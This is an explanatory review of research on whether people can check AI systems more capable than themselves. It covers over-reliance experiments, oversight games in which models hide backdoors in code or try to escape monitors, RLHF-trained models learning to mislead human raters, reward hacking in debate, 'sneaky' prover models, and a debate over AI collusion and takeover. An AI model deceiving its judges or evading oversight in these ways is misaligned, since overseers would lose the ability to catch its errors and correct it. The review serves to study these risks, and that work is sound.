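| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from only four people per set of questions, because the researchers left out one person in each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which wouldn't happen if nobody knew it. They said it helped to ask the model for single facts, to pose each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the answer changed. If such questioning explained the gain, ordinary people might be able to supervise a better system just by questioning it.

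Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examining the model helped. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove that cross-examination was useless. The explanation also doesn't cover the stories, which participants didn't have time to read. There, they checked the model's answers by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text.

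Answering what you know can raise accuracy without any ability to judge the system's answers. Suppose people think they know 40% of the questions, are right on 95% of those, and accept the model's answer on the others. If the model is right 60% of the time on both kinds, together they score

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 74%,

which is 14 points better than the model alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, the gain shrinks to 2 points. At 95% it disappears, and at 99% people lower the score by 1.6 points, because they now overrule the model mostly when it is right. They never catch an error on a question they don't know, and as a system improves, more and more of its remaining errors are likely to be on such questions.

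### Looking for confirmation

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people four questions each that few people would know the answer to, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. People gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions and the people who used it on 69%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's own score. This group did better than the first group when the model was wrong.

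Detailed results in the study's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), show where people lost points. Across both groups, the model's original answer was wrong 192 times, and people answered 72 of those questions correctly. They also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions will work less well against a more consistent system, and it may fail entirely against one that is good at deceiving.

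In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also had the model's suggestions about what to look up. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, averaged 73%. So having both the AI's answer and the research was no better than having either one alone.

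The ten varied much more in their scores than the freelancers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but we would expect this pattern if most people who saw the answers accepted them.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong, although the research should have exposed some of the errors. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The same pattern appeared in a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer.

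Two biases probably combined here. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually right, so they began their research leaning towards its answer and then favoured evidence that agreed with it. One who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

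Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find a mistake. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should then raise their confidence from 75% to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%.

If the research would expose four wrong answers in five, the figure would be 94%. People seem to act as if their searches were this reliable. But experts thought only 39% of the research suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Likewise, the ministers' failure to find a mistake in the forty pages should reassure them only to the extent that they would have expected to find one if it were there.

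### When the AI is the better of the two

These results fit a much larger body of evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

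Two of the tasks used the same design, and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that doing a task well and knowing when to trust your own answer take the same skill. People who lack that skill therefore answer badly and also misjudge when to overrule the AI.

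People can trust a system too little as well as too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and people overruled it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice. About 32% of the advice they rejected was wrong, compared with 25% if they had rejected advice at random. If people kept these rejection rates with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would reject nearly 14 right answers for every wrong one.

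Most of the 106 experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies of generative AI, such as chatbots. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons also included the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

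### Evidence without a verdict

People can still help a better system if they handle only the cases where it is weak. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote.

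The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. Agreement was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, while the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Sending just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided people where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem. The most useful display showed only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its conclusions. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't lower it where the AI was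 wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When people with this evidence voted, the combined system reached 91.3%.

Some of that gain may not last. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, and some of the people who voted with the evidence had already practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7% accuracy. Showing people the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

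The ministers could try something similar by giving the satellite photographs and intercepts behind the forty pages to analysts who haven't seen the recommendation. The analysts would form their own view of the rival's plans, with no recommendation to confirm. But they would still depend on the evidence the adviser chose, and a misleading adviser could choose photographs that support the wrong conclusion.

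Sending doubtful cases to people also requires an AI that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems that audit patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A system trying to mislead people could defeat this method by giving the same wrong answer all 50 times.

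### Newer models

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, but later experiments with newer models had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents and deception. For the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, they showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct answers, and their accuracy did not clearly improve where the model was wrong.

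*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people catch. The study used 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three people. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from the model, each with a reason, this fell to 20.6%, even though the researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden which one the model preferred.

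Shi and colleagues also had Gemini split each question into parts and fill in the ones it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but they were right on only 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would think it had improved its human checks, even though people were catching 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The models were only slightly more accurate than the people, so the study doesn't show what happens with a much better system.

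The gain from sending doubtful cases to people has been hard to repeat. Shi and colleagues calculated that always picking the right source would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%, but the methods they tried averaged 0.3 points below the better source. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points.

One of the more hopeful results comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people checked whether cases met a list of legal requirements. The AI alone did better than unaided people on every requirement, but people who used it caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either alone. This is likely because each requirement was a narrow question that people could check for themselves. The ministers can similarly check a claim about a port by photographing it, but much of the forty pages can't be checked so directly.

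### Committing to an answer first

Most remedies for over-reliance either make people consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jain and colleagues' results give reason for caution about the second kind, since people who saw the AI's reasoning and confidence still followed it when it was wrong. Getting people to deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although they tend to like it less. Making it more worthwhile to check can also help (*Is That Clear?*, 2026).

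A common way to make people think first is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Studies cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance. But it wasn't enough in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where everyone in the two main groups wrote down a probability first and they still became more confident in wrong answers. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether the step helped.

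People who can't judge an answer could also say so, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the effect of advice that is usually right is still unknown. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people solving reasoning puzzles were less accurate with faulty AI advice than with no AI. Consulting the AI also made them more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

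A first answer is probably most useful if the person can't revise it. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided answers corrected more than a third of the AI's errors, but many of those corrections were missing from the answers people gave with its help. The chiefs of staff could therefore hand in their own written view of a question and let someone else look into any disagreement with the adviser.

That would take a lot of work. With the earlier accuracy figures (95% for the AI and 70% for people), people would disagree with the AI on 32 of every 100 questions. These would include three or four of the AI's five errors, but the other 28 or so would be false alarms. That is too many for forecasts of the wheat price, but a government might accept them for the few decisions that could start a war.

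## Does human checking still work as the gap grows?

In experiments so far, people missed many of the AI's errors even though it was seldom much more capable than they were. There are two reasons to expect checking to get harder as the gap widens. Answers become harder to understand, even when the system is honest. And systems trained to win people's approval learn what convinces people, so they can mislead them even about things they would otherwise understand.

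### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the gap affects oversight by having language models play games against each other. In each game, a model called the Guard tries to catch or stop a model called the Houdini. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If the Houdini's rating is *D* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance is

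1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

That is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

Each model had one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in every game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model too weak to play a game to gain nothing from being slightly more able. Above that level, they expected its skill to rise steadily with general ability until it played perfectly.

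One test used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. Once a model has found this strategy, a far more intelligent one can't play any better. Questions with a ceiling like this suit human judges. For example, anyone who can multiply can check a pair of factors, no matter how capable the system that found them.

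The other four games were closer to real oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
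| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, while a random player would almost never win the other games. All four figures fall further as the gap grows. For comparison, the American safety standard for nuclear reactors requires the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year.

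Engels and colleagues estimated these percentages from curves fitted to the game results. The percentages are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps can make the whole chain less likely to succeed. For example, if the gap is 400 points and the game is fair, meaning that equally able players each win half the time, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time.

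Now suppose the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage. A single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, the overall success rate falls to 56%. So intermediate systems can help people supervise a much stronger one, but only on tasks where checking is easier than deceiving.

These games had no human players, so they can't show how well people would do. The models were instructed to deceive, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. The debaters couldn't work together against the judge. The calculation treats each step in the chain as independent, although a mistake at one step could easily cause others. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like, not just ability.

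The percentages are therefore rough, but they do show that the effect of the gap differed between games. Stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but they were no better than weaker ones at hiding faults in programs. In the debates, the result depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters', probably because a better liar also faced a better opponent. If that holds for people, human judges won't do much worse as debaters improve, but they won't do better either unless their own ability increases.

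### Learning what convinces people

Developers have long trained chatbots by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds of answers that get high ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this method on question answering and programming, using models that are now old. The models learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

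The researchers then rewarded an answer only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed all its tests. The models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, so people said they were unsure. Training for correctness therefore doesn't ensure that people will accept right answers, and training for approval can lead them to accept wrong ones.

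A system can learn to mislead without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever works. Suppose a judge accepts only 5% of wrong arguments. If training tries 50 different wrong arguments, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%,

and training will then reward more arguments like it. A judge's error rate on ordinary arguments therefore says little about how often that judge will be wrong about arguments that training has selected.

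Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, sees the same problem in the board game Go. In an interview Tom Reed recorded in June 2026 for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Irving explained that a model trained to beat one weak opponent learns bad habits that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, an amateur player, also gets worse after playing too many weak opponents. A human judge whose ability stays the same while the system improves is like the weak opponent.

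Debate is meant to help because the other debater has a reason to expose a trick. The first results from training models this way are mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters for convincing a weaker language model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In a separate study from their debates about hidden articles, Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared debate training with standard training on feedback from an AI model. They provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It seems that an opponent removes some of the incentive to cheat, but that tricks will survive if the judge can't recognise them even after someone points them out.

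Those tricks are most dangerous when the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a jury of different kinds of judges could reduce the risk. Suppose three judges each accept 5% of wrong arguments, and their errors are independent. Only 0.7% of wrong arguments fool a majority, and the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds falls from 92% with a single judge to about 30%. If the judges all have the same blind spots, it stays at 92%. Even with independent errors, the chance rises to 97% after 500 attempts in training, so a varied jury makes exploitation harder but can't prevent it if training continues for long enough. The evidence that juries help is also limited so far. Carro and colleagues found that voting made groups of people more accurate, but didn't reliably do the same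 for AI panels.

### Training for answers that are easier to check

Developers can also reward a system for making its correct answers easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" role. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

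Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used only a small model as the judge. This suggests a developer could make a system's answers clearer to people without asking people to rate them.

But people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same process also produced a model that was better at fooling them. The model trained to give clear answers also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The researchers could reward the right solutions only because they had an answer key. Nobody has one for advice about a strait or an interest rate, so a developer would again have to hope that good behaviour carries over from questions that people can score.

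### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at an alignment conference called ILIAD III, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes whether training can be made to work for systems far beyond human ability. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by listing their disagreements, raising a hand higher the more strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving strongly disagreed.

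Yudkowsky gave the reasons for this pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns from their ratings learns the errors too. A system that is better than its checkers at a task also considers options they haven't thought of, and they can't foresee all the consequences of its proposals. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before they use it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

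Irving accepts much of this, saying in the June interview that no oversight method now in use is certain to work at scale and that all the evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. Behaviour could change suddenly when systems pass human ability. Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Current models also become less accurate after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them may reveal little about debates between superintelligent systems.

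Irving's best reason for hope is that people may not have to find a system's tricks themselves. Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, drafted state laws containing clauses that gave him more power, and nobody noticed until the laws had passed. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the clauses, and the legislators would have understood the problem immediately. In the same way, people could supervise a system far more capable than they are if a rival as capable as the system had good reason to expose its tricks.

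Yudkowsky rejects this kind of plan in his essay, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems could reason about each other's code and cooperate, so people could no longer play them off against each other. Irving partly answers this in his interview by saying that developers can monitor AI systems much more closely than anyone could monitor Moses, and can intervene throughout their training. That makes secret cooperation harder, but it doesn't show that people would detect it. A rival system also can't help if it can't find the flaw, and Irving said the problem of obfuscated arguments had no good solution yet.

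They differ most over how much error the process can tolerate. Both think people may get only one chance. Irving compares two kinds of failure that might each affect 20% of new superintelligent models. Developers can notice and fix a model that is less capable than they hoped, but a misaligned model may take over the world, and then nobody can try again. With a 20% risk of takeover in each generation, the chance of getting through five generations without one would be 33%.

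Irving hopes that a model whose behaviour is close enough to good will help people train a successor that behaves at least as well, so that errors shrink from one generation to the next. If alignment needs a precise target, Irving expects people to miss it. Yudkowsky expects small errors in what a system has learned to become disastrous as the system grows more powerful. Wen and colleagues' models became better at exploiting people's errors, as Yudkowsky would predict, while Kenton and colleagues' new results suggest that a rival model can reduce cheating, as Irving hopes. These experiments can't settle the disagreement, because all of the models were far weaker than the systems Irving and Yudkowsky were debating.

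Christiano's view is in between. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises him as saying that better ways of grading models' work should help for the next few generations. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution. People would then have to judge whether that solution works, which Yudkowsky thinks they can't do. Irving thinks development should slow down now, because the methods that work may be several times slower or more expensive than those that don't, and companies in a race may be unwilling to use them.

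### Testing whether people still understand

Human checking could also fail because there is too much to check, long before any of it is too hard to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this is already starting to happen at AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic also says that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding the result.

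Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was increasing while reviewers made fewer comments per line. Comments were much rarer on code from automated accounts. This is only indirect evidence, because a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it.

An October 2026 proposal would test the people as well as the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible would have to explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No one person would need to understand everything, but somebody on the team would have to understand each important part.

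The team would need a thorough understanding of how the work was designed, how it behaves and how they carried it out, but only a good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that piece of work and hold back any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem, though they could appeal. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and withdraw the affected releases.

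Random audits would detect a widespread lack of understanding but probably miss a single hidden gap. If staff don't understand 10% of their work, 30 random audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one example. If they don't understand just one component out of 1,000, the chance is only 3%.

A team could also pass the audit and still be wrong, because they may have understood and believed a misleading argument. The audit exempts the causes of a model's behaviour, which is fair to the staff because nobody can fully explain them yet, but a hidden aim would be among those causes. The audits would be most useful against careless approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes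 further development depend on evidence that staff understand their work.

As the capability gap grows, more work would fail such an audit, and a company that followed the rules could move only as fast as its staff could learn. Bodkin and colleagues intend this slowdown, but it would be expensive for a company whose competitors had no such rule. It would be even harder for a government in a crisis, because the ministers can't ask the rival to wait while they study the forty pages. But they could hold audits before a crisis, picking some of the adviser's past recommendations at random and asking the officials who approved them to explain why they were right. If most couldn't, the ministers would know that their government had been deferring to the adviser while believing it was checking the advice.

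## Can a forecasting record justify trust in advice on the economy?

Hurricane forecasters already rely on an AI system whose reasoning they can't follow. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. Conventional models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, while the AI model relies on patterns in past storms and weather. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Michael Lowry on such models: "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." Google DeepMind, which developed the model, says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it surprised scientists by predicting storms'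 strength from far coarser weather data than conventional models use, and that why this works is still an open question.

Forecasters trust the model because they can score it. They measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, which requires no understanding of the model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. On storms from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

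A good record on one question may be weak evidence of skill on another, even for the same storm. The DeepMind model predicted the strength of Isaias less accurately than the center's blended forecast did. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but, as Lowry explains, its forecasts of their strength were worse than averages from past storms.

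A forecasting record is also unusually easy to build for storms. The center updates its forecast every six hours during a hurricane, the outcome is known within days, and the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. Advice on the economy has none of these advantages.

### Scoring probabilities

Economic forecasts usually come as probabilities, so a central bank can't just count right answers. It can check calibration, which means whether the events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and useless. If inflation rises in five quarters out of ten, someone who says "50%" every time is well calibrated but doesn't help the bank tell which quarters those will be.

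The Brier score measures usefulness as well. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Here are three forecasters' scores for the same ten quarters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Right direction | Brier score |
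|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% every quarter | No direction given | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% in five quarters, 20% in five | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 99% in five quarters, 1% in five | 8 of 10 | 0.196 |

The calibrated forecaster's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The overconfident one picks the right direction just as often but receives a large penalty for the two misses. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

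### The choice the bank didn't make

In a smaller disagreement than the one over the two-point rise, an AI might advise a central bank to cut its interest rate by half a point while the bank's staff recommend keeping it unchanged. The bank is aiming for 2% inflation. The AI predicts that inflation in a year will be 1.4% if the bank holds the rate and 2.0% if it cuts.

Suppose a second AI also predicts 1.4% inflation if the bank holds, but 3.0% if it cuts, and therefore agrees with the staff. The bank holds, and inflation is 1.4%. Both systems forecast this correctly, so the bank still doesn't know which was right about the cut. Two systems could keep giving opposite advice in this way and have identical forecasting records.

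When the bank does cut rates, it can see what happens next, but banks tend to cut when the economy is weak, and inflation is often low then whatever they do. Someone who compared inflation after cuts with inflation after holds could easily conclude that cuts lower inflation.

Choosing at random would solve this problem, as it does in drug trials, but slowly. If the bank met eight times a year and tossed a coin at one meeting in twenty, it would try the option it would otherwise have rejected about once every five years. It could reasonably toss a coin more often when its staff think the two options are about equally good, but it has the least need to know who is right in those cases.

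### Advice that changes behaviour

A forecaster who has been right about an economy in the past may be wrong about it once the bank acts on the forecast. People base their decisions partly on what they expect policymakers to do, so patterns in old data can break down when the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976.

Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For twenty years people have expected 2% inflation. A forecaster who studies those years will find that higher inflation reliably comes with lower unemployment, and may advise the central bank to aim for 4%. At first, unemployment falls by one point. Then workers and firms come to expect 4% inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment goes back to where it started, while inflation stays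 at 4%. The forecaster's record could have been excellent until the bank took the advice.

A very capable AI would know about the Lucas critique and try to allow for it. But the bank couldn't confirm from the AI's forecasting record that it had done so correctly, because the AI earned that record while the bank was following its own staff. If firms learned that the bank now followed an AI, they might use similar systems to predict its advice.

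The critique matters less for small decisions. A quarter-point cut like those the bank makes every few years hardly changes what people expect. A sudden two-point rise with unemployment already climbing could change their expectations a great deal, so the ministers have less reason to rely on their adviser's record when considering one.

### How long would it take to build a record?

Even for forecasts that the bank can score, it might have to wait a very long time. Suppose its staff are right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will be above 2% in a year's time, and the AI is really right about 80%. The bank wants at most a 5% chance of declaring the AI better if it is only as good as the staff, and an 80% chance of recognising that it is better if it is. The usual formula gives the number of independent questions needed:

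*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119.

On the bell curve, 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The AI would have to get at least 92 of the 119 questions right. At one question a quarter, all 119 would take about thirty years.

The calculation assumes that the bank already knows its staff are right exactly 70% of the time. If it has to measure the staff and the system on the same questions, it can learn which is more accurate only from the questions on which they disagree. It would then need about 230 questions, or 57 years, if their errors are independent.

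A large difference in accuracy shows up much sooner. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 14 questions over three and a half years are enough. An adviser only as good as the staff would get at least 13 right less than 5% of the time, while this AI would do so about 85% of the time. So although a wide capability gap makes the AI's reasoning harder to follow, it also shortens the record needed to show that the AI is better than the staff.

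Quarterly forecasts aren't independent. Someone who misjudges an oil shock will probably be wrong for several quarters. If the correlation between being right in one quarter and in the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further quarter, 119 answers give the bank only about as much information as 40 independent ones. The bank could collect answers faster by asking about other countries, but the same oil shock would affect them too. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.2 between any two, each quarter's answers give only as much information as four or five independent ones, so the bank would still need about seven years.

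By the time an AI had built up a long forecasting record, it would be out of date. In Meszaros's report, Lowry says AI weather models are updated every few months or even weeks, while conventional models are updated once a year at best. A central bank would face the same problem with its AI, and would have to decide how much an old version's record should count toward trusting the new one.

Testing an AI on past quarters is quicker than waiting for new ones, but its training data may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast, such as inflation in 2022. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about outcomes can leak into such tests in several ways, and doesn't accept the tests as proof that any AI system matches top human forecasters.

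### AI against superforecasters

The best evidence therefore comes from questions whose answers were unknown when the AI made its forecast. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The test generates others automatically from databases such as FRED, a large collection of economic statistics, so part of it resembles a central bank's everyday work.

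Until recently, people forecast better than AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, all won by professional forecasters. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. But on market questions, superforecasters still had a better Brier score in spring 2026, about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

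That lead had disappeared by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On questions generated from databases, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Across both kinds of question, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

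"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce at least as large a gap 41% of the time. That result is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction. The superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical method to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

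A more important criticism for the central bank is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, and they could do quite well by copying it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it. A forecaster who relies on the price may still be very useful, but the bank can't look up a price for what would have happened if it had cut rates last spring.

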